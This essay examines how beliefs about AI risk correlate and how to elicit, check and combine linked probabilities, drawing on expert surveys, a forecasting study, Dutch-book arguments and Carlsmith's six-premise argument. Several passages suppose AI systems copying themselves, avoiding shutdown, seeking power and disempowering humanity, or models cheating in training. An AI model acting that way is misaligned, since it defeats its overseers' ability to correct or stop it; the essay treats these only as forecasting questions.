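Some people oppose geoengineering for other reasons that are consistent with pessimism about the climate. *Determining our climate policy future* describes the objections that geoengineering replaces some risks with others and could weaken efforts to cut emissions. In *Expert perceptions of the viability and importance of solar geoengineering*, 3% of the climate experts questioned supported deploying solar geoengineering and 35% opposed it, and their comments tended towards precaution. One reader of Heninger's essay thought that many experts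 want emission cuts above all and see geoengineering as a rival approach. The more damage these experts expect, the more important the cuts seem to them. Another reader objected that no single policy can solve the whole problem, so geoengineering could supplement emission cuts rather than compete with them.

Overall, the climate survey gives Heninger little support, but it shows how easily an observer can mistake a consistent position for a mood if they haven't thought of the reason that connects the answers.

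### What a cluster of opinions can show

Field's survey came closer to the test that Heninger wanted, because it included AI safety researchers and asked more questions. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About two-thirds of the 111 who took part were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5, read a randomly assigned short text, and then rated the statements again. The statements came from common objections and counterarguments in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

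The statements in the two clusters are logically related. An AI without goals of its own has no reason to resist being switched off, so someone who expects AIs to be mere tools should also tend to think that humans can switch them off and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who reasoned consistently from different starting points would form these clusters. The clusters show that the answers go together, but not whether an argument, a mood or a shared source of information connects them.

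Field's diagram of the clusters also included only the statements with the strongest correlations. One statement it left out, that some AIs may have welfare that people should care about, had little correlation with the others. In addition, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, but a general mood would not lead people to do so.

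People who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. For example, Field asked people how well they knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than humans. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that humans can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety.

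Some of the correlation could also come from the mix of professions. Safety researchers' average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, while academics' was 3.27. If a sample combines a small group that is both well informed about safety and worried with a large group that is neither, knowledge and worry will be correlated across the sample, even if they are uncorrelated within each group.

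Reading either an emotional warning or an ordinary magazine article barely changed anyone's answers. Field took this as support for the idea that people have robust worldviews, and suggested that they may be defensive. But five minutes of reading also wouldn't change the minds of people who had already thought carefully about the arguments.

Vague questions make answers even harder to interpret, because respondents have to choose a meaning and may choose the one that suits their mood. CaML, a group that polls alignment researchers and members of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked them how much they agreed with various statements, including one that benchmarks will become useless. One reader complained that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Another had changed an answer considerably after learning what the question meant.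 A survey designed to detect a general factor would need questions precise enough that respondents don't have to choose the meaning themselves.

### Agreement on unrelated questions

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in American politics. Many people who favour strict gun control also favour a higher minimum wage and legal abortion, and many others reject all three. Hedden's *The Rational Partisan* quotes a 2016 argument by Michael Huemer that neither group is likely to be right about everything. The argument applies to logically unrelated beliefs, where the truth of one is no evidence for or against another. People who are good at finding the truth would agree with each other on such questions. But people who are bad at it should make scattered mistakes, and there is no obvious reason why a large group of them would choose the wrong answer every time.

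Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, compares this with a difficult physics quiz. Physicists would mostly agree on the right answers, while other people would guess and give widely varying ones. If one political side is right about every disputed issue, the other must be what Joshi calls "anti-reliable", or wrong more often than if it had guessed. He finds it more likely that both sides hold their views for reasons that have little to do with truth, such as social influence or a biased selection of evidence. He advises anyone who agrees with one side on everything to become less confident.

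Joshi cites data on 406 people's views on nine political issues. Support for a higher minimum wage had a correlation of 0.44 with the belief that police treat African Americans unfairly. A single weighted combination of the answers, roughly a left–right scale, accounted for 44% of their variation.

A combination like this can also come from a real common cause. Suppose half the people in a survey accept K, the simple recipe in the invented example, and half reject it, and each group answers "yes" to S, H and W with the probabilities given there. A single combination then accounts for 57% of the variation in their answers, even though mood has no effect on them.

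Joshi makes an exception for a "core error". An engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get every calculation about a landing wrong, because they all depend on it. Beliefs about AI often have this structure. If K is false, people who accept it will tend to be wrong about timelines, alignment and policy together. We would then expect a disagreement about K to produce two opposed camps, and Huemer's argument doesn't apply. It is stronger against Korzekwa's four extra beliefs, which have less to do with K or with each other.

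Hedden rejects the argument even for unrelated questions. He imagines a large population in which some people think for themselves and others copy all their answers from an opinion leader. Everyone is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong on each question. Suppose 1,000 people think for themselves about three unrelated yes-or-no questions, and each person has a 60% chance of getting any one question right. About 216 will get all three right, 144 will give each of the three sets of answers with one mistake, 96 will give each of the three sets with two mistakes, and 64 will get all three wrong. Most people make at least one mistake, but the fully correct set is still the most common. Any other large cluster probably consists of people who followed a leader. They need not be anti-reliable, since their leader was also more likely to be right than wrong on each question.

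Hedden concludes that people who find themselves in a cluster should become more confident that they are right about everything. With ten questions, the chance that any one person gets them all right is about 0.6%. For someone at the centre of one of two clusters, it is about 50%. But if the clusters disagree on a question and nothing else shows which is right, people should lower their confidence in their own answer to it from 60% to about 50%.

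He suspects that the model is unrealistic in many ways, but says his conclusion needs only a large number of independent people who do better than chance. Nobody can yet check whether that is true of forecasts about superintelligence. The model also suggests that, in a survey, people who copy a leader will give identical sets of answers, while people who think for themselves will differ on a question or two, as leogao did.

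Following one's own side can be reasonable too. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) attributes people's greater trust in political allies to their inference that those allies are more likely to be right. Someone who finds a group of researchers convincing on timelines might trust them on government policy for the same reason. The two beliefs are then linked by an opinion of the group's judgement, so the link is reliable only to the extent that this opinion is accurate.

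### Tests for a spurious link

A forecaster who suspects that a link between two beliefs comes from mood can start by naming a mechanism for the link. This test is weak on its own, because people can find plausible mechanisms in both directions for many pairs of beliefs, including short timelines and fast takeoff. Looking for a mechanism that would reverse the link is more informative. A forecaster who can think of only gloomy mechanisms for every pair may be looking for reasons to support a mood.

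Another test is to write a plausible story that mixes gloomy and cheerful answers. Heninger suggests choosing one or the other at random for each of his nine questions, then trying to describe a future that fits. All but two of the 512 possible combinations are mixed.

In the invented example, one mixed combination is short timelines, easy alignment and a weak policy response, with a probability of 0.08. Developers might reach powerful AI quickly by training models like today's, and find that the models readily adopt human values, before any legislature acts. The six mixed combinations together have a probability of 0.48. Someone who accepts those numbers but can't imagine any of the mixed futures is treating the links as much stronger than the numbers imply. Being able to imagine a mixed future shows less about the links, since a vivid story can describe a very unlikely future.

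The forecaster can also check whether the link remains once the common cause is held fixed. In the invented example, someone already certain of K would learn nothing more about alignment from timelines. If a forecaster is certain of K but still gives hard alignment a probability of 0.9 under short timelines and 0.4 under long ones, K doesn't explain the link. A second common cause or a direct effect may explain it, but if the forecaster can't name one, mood becomes a more likely explanation. Survey researchers can do something similar by comparing only respondents who agree about K.

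Finally, a forecaster who keeps records can check whether evidence on one question changed the answer to an unrelated one. Suppose an experiment shows that a promising training method fails to stop models from cheating. This is a reason to expect alignment to take more work, but not to expect the price of computing power to fall faster. If the forecaster raises both estimates on the same day, mood is a likely cause. Respondents to Field's survey rated the same statements before and after reading, which could have revealed this kind of spillover, but their answers changed too little.

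Evidence can legitimately affect a distant belief through a common cause, such as K in the invented example. It is therefore best to write down which questions are unrelated before the news arrives, because a connection is easy to think of afterwards.

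## Putting numbers on the links and checking that they agree

A mechanism gives a link a direction, but someone still has to judge how strong the link is. The number of judgements grows quickly with the number of beliefs. A full joint table for nine yes-or-no beliefs covers 512 combinations of true and false, and it needs 511 separate estimates because the probabilities must add up to 1. Practical methods need far fewer, usually because they assume that most of the links follow from a small number of others.

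| What people estimate for nine beliefs | Estimates needed |
|---|---|
| Every combination of true and false | 511 |
| Each belief alone, and how each would change every other | 81 |
| Each belief alone, and each pair together | 45 |
| Two common causes, and each belief under all four combinations of them | 39 |
| One common cause, and each belief with and without it | 19 |
| A chain in which each belief depends only on the one before | 17 |

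### Asking about the common cause

A forecaster names a common cause, such as K, the simple recipe in the invented example, and estimates its probability. The forecaster then estimates the probability of each belief twice, once supposing that K is true and once supposing that it is false. For nine beliefs that makes 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 numbers, and every joint probability follows from them. The answers can't contradict each other, because no two of them determine the same quantity. With only three beliefs, this method takes seven numbers, as many as the full table. But each question is about only one belief, which may make it easier to think about.

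The method leaves out any link that K doesn't explain. If a direct answer differs from what the 19 numbers imply, such as a P(H|S) of 0.9 instead of 0.68, a link may be missing. Another weakness is that two people who both give K a probability of 0.5 may have different recipes in mind.

### Conditional pairs and trees

A conditional question pair asks for the probability of one event if another happens, and again if it doesn't. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and pairs that question with each of four nearer-term indicators. The indicators came from a Forecasting Research Institute study with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters.

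Forecasters can give a pair of conditional answers without agreeing on a hidden cause. If the condition concerns the near future, they will also find out fairly soon which answer applies.

However, the probabilities of pairs don't determine the probabilities of larger combinations. Suppose someone gives S, H and W a probability of 0.5 each, and each pair a joint probability of 0.34, as in the invented example. The probability of all three can then be anything from 0.18 to 0.34, since it can't exceed the probability of any pair. The lower limit is 0.18 because S occurs with H in 0.34 of cases and with W in 0.34, which adds up to 0.68, but S occurs in only 0.5, so the two groups must overlap by at least 0.18. The example's figure of 0.26 also assumes that the beliefs are independent once K is known.

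McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of recording longer chains of dependence. They asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each event to the events that depend directly on it. Each event has a probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. A chain of nine yes-or-no beliefs, each depending directly only on the one before, needs 17 probabilities.

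A tree saves work only if the expert cuts branches. A full tree for three yes-or-no indicators followed by a yes-or-no long-term question needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 probabilities, as many as the full table for four events. Cutting a branch assumes that some earlier answer no longer matters, which may be wrong.

Experts may also draw different trees, so their probabilities are for different events. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes a partial remedy. One forecaster uses the structure of another's model but fills in their own probabilities and sees what follows. If the results still differ, the forecasters can find which probabilities cause the difference.

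### Cross-impact analysis and prediction markets

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, early researchers of long-range forecasting, developed cross-impact analysis in the 1960s. An analyst gives each event an initial probability, then fills in a grid showing how much each event would raise or lower the probability of every other. A computer picks an event at random, randomly determines whether it happens, adjusts the remaining probabilities, and repeats this until no events are left. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes its revised probability.

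To fill in the grid, the analyst has to consider every pair in both directions. The grid can also include direct effects, such as a law that delays AI. But the initial probabilities should already account for these influences, so the simulation can count them twice.

Suppose S and H both start at 0.5, and each would raise the other to 0.68 if it happened. If the analyst enters no adjustment for an event that doesn't happen, H has a probability of 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.59 in runs that settle S first, and 0.5 in runs that settle H first. If both orders are equally likely, H averages 0.545, an increase from 0.5 without any new evidence. The increase disappears if the analyst also lowers H to 0.32 when S doesn't happen, and S to 0.32 when H doesn't.

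The economist Robin Hanson proposed letting traders set the probabilities in a combinatorial prediction market. A computer stores a probability for every combination of events and offers bets on any of them, including bets that count only if some other event happens. A trader who thinks a probability is wrong can bet to change it, and gains if the change raised the probability of what actually happened.

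For example, S and H might start as independent events, each with a probability of 0.5. A trader who raises P(H|S) to 0.68 changes the probability of S and H together from 0.25 to 0.34, and the probability of S without H from 0.25 to 0.16. One common rule awards points equal to 100 times the natural logarithm of the new probability of the actual outcome divided by the old one. The trader would then win about 31 points if S and H both happen, lose about 45 if S happens without H, and neither win nor lose if S doesn't happen.

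This trade raises P(H) to 0.59. But another trader who thinks H is less likely when S is false has a reason to lower P(H|not S), and setting it to 0.32 would bring P(H) back to 0.5. The stored probabilities stay coherent after each trade, and traders can work on just the links they know about.

The obstacles to running a market on linked events are mostly practical. Forty yes-or-no events have over a trillion combinations, so a large market has to treat many links as absent, just as a tree does. Each link also needs enough traders. Somebody must be able to judge the outcome, which is difficult for a question such as whether alignment turned out to be hard. Nobody could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction.

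### Which questions would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts to investigate a disagreement about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which took place in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were worried about AI and eleven were sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

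The median probability was 25% among the concerned participants and 0.10% among the sceptics. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the gap.

The researchers then looked for what they called cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 selected questions and about an hour on each of four. All but one concerned events by 2030. For each event C, participants gave its probability and the probability of catastrophe, U, if C happened.

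Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast of U:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

D measures how far a new probability, a, is from the old one, b. The formula weights each change by how likely the person thinks it is. For example, the median sceptic would raise the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. But sceptics gave such disasters a probability of less than 0.3%, so the question ranked low for them.

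The researchers also divided each score by the highest possible score, which comes from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. In the invented example, learning that S is true raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.68, and learning that S is false lowers it to 0.32. D is 0.066 in both cases, using natural logarithms, and the maximum is 0.693, so learning whether S is true provides about 10% as much information about H as learning H would. Learning whether K is true would provide 28%.

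On each participant's most informative question, the median score was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. A score of about 5% could come from someone who starts with a forecast of 25%, gives the event in the question a 20% chance, and would move their forecast to about 6% if it happened and 30% if it didn't.

These scores measure how much one person would learn, but a question that informs both sides may still leave them as far apart as before. The researchers therefore also calculated how much each answer would change the disagreement between every sceptic and every concerned participant. One of the best questions for narrowing it was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For a typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael, the numbers were these:

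| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The expected gap between Yael's and Blake's forecasts shrinks by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point, because evaluators will probably find nothing, which would reassure Yael. If they did find these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise much further than Blake's, and the gap would widen.

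Other questions would probably widen the disagreement, because each group would learn most from the views of people like themselves. The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk, but the answer wouldn't change the median sceptic's forecast. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

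Some people in the study also gave the same link opposite signs. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, estimated the risk of catastrophe with and without world economic growth of more than 15% in some year before 2070. Vincent put the risk at 60% with such growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that economically useful AI and dangerous AI probably have a lot in common. Stella put it at 1% with the growth and 19.8% without it. The question excluded production by AI outside human control, so Stella took the growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful systems. Across both groups, ten people thought this growth would indicate higher risk, eight lower risk and four no change.

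A supposition can also be read in two ways. A participant asked about the risk of catastrophe if governments regulate AI might estimate the effect of the rules themselves, or consider what kind of world would lead governments to pass them. The rules could reduce the risk even though their existence suggests that AI has become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues thought most participants had answered in the second way, which is right for measuring a link between beliefs but not for judging a policy.

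Even a careful answer may not be stable. Participants spent ten minutes on one version of the question about AI copying itself and an hour on another with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median probability that evaluators would find these abilities was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long one. The sceptics' median risk of catastrophe if evaluators did find them was 0.25% in the ten-minute version and 1% in the hour-long one.

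Most of the gap between the groups therefore remained unexplained. Events before 2030 may be weak evidence about the rest of the century, or the project may have missed better questions. The researchers also didn't ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened together. The 5% figures can't be added up, because two cruxes may provide much of the same information.

### Checking whether the numbers agree

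Conditional probabilities have to average out to the marginal probability. This limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A sceptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. One sceptic in the study noticed this kind of problem unprompted. They thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that the forecast was probably already too low.

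Rosenberg and colleagues checked their participants' answers and asked people to revise impossible ones. Out of 647 sets of forecasts, they dropped six that were still contradictory and seven that implied catastrophe was certain or impossible if an event didn't happen. But they asked only for P(C), P(U) and P(U|C), and calculated P(U|not C) from those. They could detect an inconsistency only when the result was below 0 or above 1, so they could have missed many.

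Suppose a forecaster states P(S) = 0.5, P(H|S) = 0.68 and P(H) = 0.5. These numbers are coherent, and they imply that P(H|not S) is 0.32. But when asked for P(H|not S) directly, the forecaster says 0.2. P(H) should then be 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.44, not 0.5.

Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at the stated probabilities, that guarantees the forecaster's opponent a profit. Here the opponent sells the forecaster a ticket that pays 1 if H is true, and buys 0.48 of a ticket on S and two conditional tickets, which refund their price if the condition fails.

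| Opponent's bet | S and H | S, not H | H, not S | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a ticket on H for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Buy a ticket on H given S for 0.68 | +0.32 | −0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a ticket on H given not S for 0.20 | 0 | 0 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Buy 0.48 of a ticket on S at 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Total | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

The sure profit is 0.06 for each ticket on H, the difference between 0.5 and 0.44. The check is useful even if nobody places the bets, because it shows that the forecaster's answers can't all be right, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

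A group's median answers can fail this check even if every member is coherent. In the quick version of the question about AI copying itself, the concerned group's median risk of catastrophe was 25% at the start, 20% if evaluators found the abilities and 12% if they didn't. No single person could coherently hold all three numbers. The medians came from different people, so anyone studying links should work with each person's numbers before combining them.

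### Why repair needs the reasons

Changing any one of the four numbers would make the invented forecast coherent. An automatic method could instead make small changes to several of them.

| Repair | S | H given S | H given not S | H | S and H together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower H | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Raise H given S | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Raise H given not S | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
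| Raise S | 0.625 | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| Make the smallest overall change | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The last row uses a method called projection, which finds the nearest coherent set of numbers. The forecaster's answers give H a probability of 0.5, S and H together 0.34, and H without S 0.10. The last two should add up to the first but fall 0.06 short, so projection moves each number by 0.02, to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.12.

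In this case the forecaster's reasoning would show which repair is right. The forecaster's answer of 0.2 for P(H|not S) is the probability of hard alignment if K is false. The forecaster had treated "timelines are long" as though it meant "there is no simple recipe", but K still has a probability of 0.2 when S is false, so the correct answer is 0.32. Projection changes three numbers that were right or nearly so, and leaves P(H|not S) well below its correct value.

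Whatever happens, projection lowers the total error on those three events by 0.0012, if we score each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). But an individual forecast can get worse. If H turns out to be true, lowering its forecast from 0.5 to 0.48 will have made it less accurate. Someone who cares mainly about H may lose accuracy by making the set coherent.

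A coherent set of probabilities can be badly wrong. The invented example would still be coherent if its three beliefs were treated as independent, but the probability that all three are true would fall by about half. Almost all the forecasts in the *Roots of Disagreement* study passed its coherence check, yet the two groups' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

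### How language models do

People increasingly ask language models for forecasts, often one question at a time. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested whether such answers are consistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next return was to fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges. They asked about each range in a separate session, so the models couldn't see their other answers. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date, then calculated the largest profit per unit of total stake that an opponent could guarantee by betting on the model's probabilities.

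By this measure the forecaster above scores 0.02, because an opponent could make the same 0.06 with three one-unit bets, on H, on S and H together, and on H without S. The score is also the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, so the forecaster would have to change at least one of those three probabilities by 0.02 or more to make them coherent.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average score of 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, so some of its probabilities would typically have had to change by about 20 percentage points to form a coherent set. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors (Brier scores) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a model can be coherent and still inaccurate, for example if it is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

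Andrews and Sarkar ran further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about two stocks together, or about several days, made its answers less coherent. This was partly because there were more questions, but incoherence also increased when the researchers kept the number of questions the same and linked the events more closely. Irrelevant remarks could increase incoherence even more, and it rose sharply when the person asking mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model nearly always gave exactly the same answer.

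Asking all 14 questions in one query almost eliminated the problem. A human forecaster can try the same remedy by writing all the linked questions on one page before answering any. But the evidence comes from one model and one kind of question, about stock returns, which have clear categories that beliefs about alignment lack.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried to repair incoherent forecasts without losing accuracy. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as its opposite, a full set of alternatives, or a series of broader and narrower versions. The researchers then trained a small language model to read the forecasts for each group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them together.

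They tested the method on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, scoring accuracy only on the original questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations among sets of alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model asked to repair the forecasts without training | +4.0% | −100% |

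The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. Yuan and colleagues warn that projection can also reduce accuracy, although it helped on average here. When they removed the reasoning from their own method, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as for projection, so most of the method's advantage seems to depend on the reasons behind the forecasts.

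The method handles only strict logical relationships, such as that a candidate who wins by five points has also won by at least one. It does not cover probabilistic links such as P(H|S) = 0.68, which logic alone does not determine. Yuan and colleagues leave these "soft" relationships to future research. Someone must also specify in advance which questions are related.

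## Combining linked beliefs into one probability

Multiplying probabilities gives the chance that several things are all true, even when they are closely linked, as long as each probability after the first is estimated assuming that everything earlier in the list has happened. Yudkowsky argues that people tend to fail to make that assumption properly and shouldn't estimate probabilities by multiplying steps at all. Others reply that the method is sound and that the errors come from the numbers people put into it.

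### The chain rule

For three events, the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The product of the first two factors is the joint probability of A and B, by the definition of conditional probability. Multiplying by the third gives the joint probability of A, B and C, and each further event adds another factor.

For S, H and W in the invented example, the rule gives 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76, or about 0.26, which matches the joint probability in the first table.

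One participant in a LessWrong discussion illustrated the rule with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance that the first 100 beans are all blue is one in three, because after the first blue bean every later factor is 1. Multiplying one third by itself 100 times wrongly treats the draws as independent and gives a probability near zero.

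Links can also make the later factors smaller. If hard alignment prompted governments to act, W might have a probability of only 0.3 given H. The joint probability of H and W would then be 0.15, whereas multiplying their marginals of 0.5 each would give 0.25.

### Six stages of a nomination

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver thought Trump would have to get through six stages, ending with a possible fight at the party convention. *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), a Hot Air blog post about the forecast, quotes Silver's explanation that the 2% comes from assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage (0.5 multiplied by itself six times is about 1.6%).

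According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a reference website, Trump had passed the first four stages by late March 2016, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. If he still had a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages, his chance of the nomination should have been 25%.

A common cause could explain most of the difference. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 80% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 20% chance. Before the contest started, his chance of passing each stage, taken alone, would still be 50%. But each success would be evidence that he was strong, so his chance of passing the next stage would rise.

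| Stage | Chance of passing it after passing all earlier ones, if independent | The same, with the common cause | Chance of passing every stage so far, if independent | The same, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 50% | 68% | 25% | 34% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 50% | 76% | 12.5% | 26% |
| Winnowing | 50% | 79% | 6.3% | 21% |
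| Delegate accumulation | 50% | 80% | 3.1% | 16% |
| Endgame | 50% | 80% | 1.6% | 13% |

With the common cause, Trump starts with a 13% chance of the nomination. After four successes he is almost certainly a strong candidate, and his chance rises to 64%. That is still below the market price, but traders could also see polls and delegate counts, which this calculation leaves out.

A low starting figure could have been reasonable. A forecaster who gave only a 6% chance that Trump was strong, and otherwise used the same numbers, would also have started at 1.6% but would have reached 61% after Trump won the fourth stage. Arbital similarly suggests that Silver may have been right to think the nomination unlikely in advance, and that his more probable error was to think that a Trump who had already won four stages would have at most a 50% chance of winning each of the next two.

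In May 2016 Silver reviewed what had gone wrong. Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016) quotes him as saying that the early odds were educated guesses, not based on a statistical model, and that he had been too slow to change his mind. In another passage, quoted on the website MetaFilter in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. The 13% in the table falls in that range by chance, since the 0.8 and 0.2 come from the invented example. One nomination can't show which figure was right, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

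### The objections to multiple-stage arguments

A multiple-stage argument lists steps that must all occur and multiplies their probabilities. Yudkowsky's case against such arguments, set out on Arbital, has three main parts.

One criticism is that people don't fully take the earlier steps as given when they estimate the later ones. Silver knew about conditional probability, but it is hard to revise one's other beliefs as much after imagining Trump win four stages as after watching him do it. Silver expected the Republican Party to go to extraordinary lengths to stop Trump if he got far enough. But in most futures where Trump reached the last stage, the party would already have tried and failed to stop him, which is a reason to doubt that it could.

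Another criticism is that some of the listed steps may not be necessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight never took place. Anyone who had counted that fight as a required step with a 50% chance of success would have wrongly halved their estimate of his chances. The chain rule gives the probability of one route to an outcome, and the probabilities of other routes have to be added.

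The remaining objection is that most people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely. In an example from a LessWrong dialogue, someone splits a claim with a true probability of 0.9 into 24 parts. If they give each part a probability of 0.95, which sounds generous, the product is 0.29. Each part would need about 0.996 for the product to be 0.9. A sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a reason to list more steps.

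People who have read about overconfidence may be especially easy to mislead in this way, because they have learned to distrust high probabilities. The 75% market price implied roughly an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then be nominated at the convention, figures that might have seemed reckless to someone who hadn't seen the market price.

Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned like this and calls it "a doomed methodology".

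In defence of the method, the chain rule is a theorem. Each objection is about a wrong input, such as a marginal probability used in place of a conditional one, or an optional step treated as necessary. A forecaster who gives only an overall figure still depends on the same links, but nobody else can see how they treated them. Listing the steps at least lets critics find the one they dispute.

There is also little evidence that the method gives low answers in general. A LessWrong user who agreed with much of Yudkowsky's case wrote in 2023 that they had often seen people claim that multiplying steps produces systematically low probabilities, but had never seen good evidence for it. Silver's forecast became the standard example because it went wrong, so it can't show how often such forecasts go wrong.

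These objections justify checking a product of probabilities, but they are not strong enough to justify abandoning it. One check is to group the later steps and estimate their combined probability. Before the first debate, Silver could have asked himself what chance he would give Trump if only two stages remained. If his answer was well above 25%, at least one of his 50% figures for those stages was too low.

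### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known multi-stage argument about AI. He split one kind of AI catastrophe into six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Lifland later gave his own probabilities for the same premises in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

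| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would do so but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
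| This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 80% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 30% |

The totals differ by a factor of almost six, although Lifland at most doubled any one of Carlsmith's figures, because small disagreements multiply along with the probabilities. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the total, but modest changes could have produced it, such as raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 56%.

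Carlsmith can't have made the simplest mistake, because he wrote down what each premise supposes. It is harder to tell whether he adjusted his probabilities enough for those suppositions. The fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already sought power and done enormous damage. That is a reason to raise its probability, since people who let this happen may be bad at controlling AI, but also a reason to lower it, since the damage would warn them and they might switch such systems off.

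Grouping the steps helps here too. Multiplied together, Carlsmith's figures for the third, fourth and fifth premises imply about a 10% chance that humanity would lose control if powerful AI became possible and people had strong reasons to build it. Lifland's figures imply 54%. Readers can compare both with their own answer to that one question, without judging how each premise affects the next.

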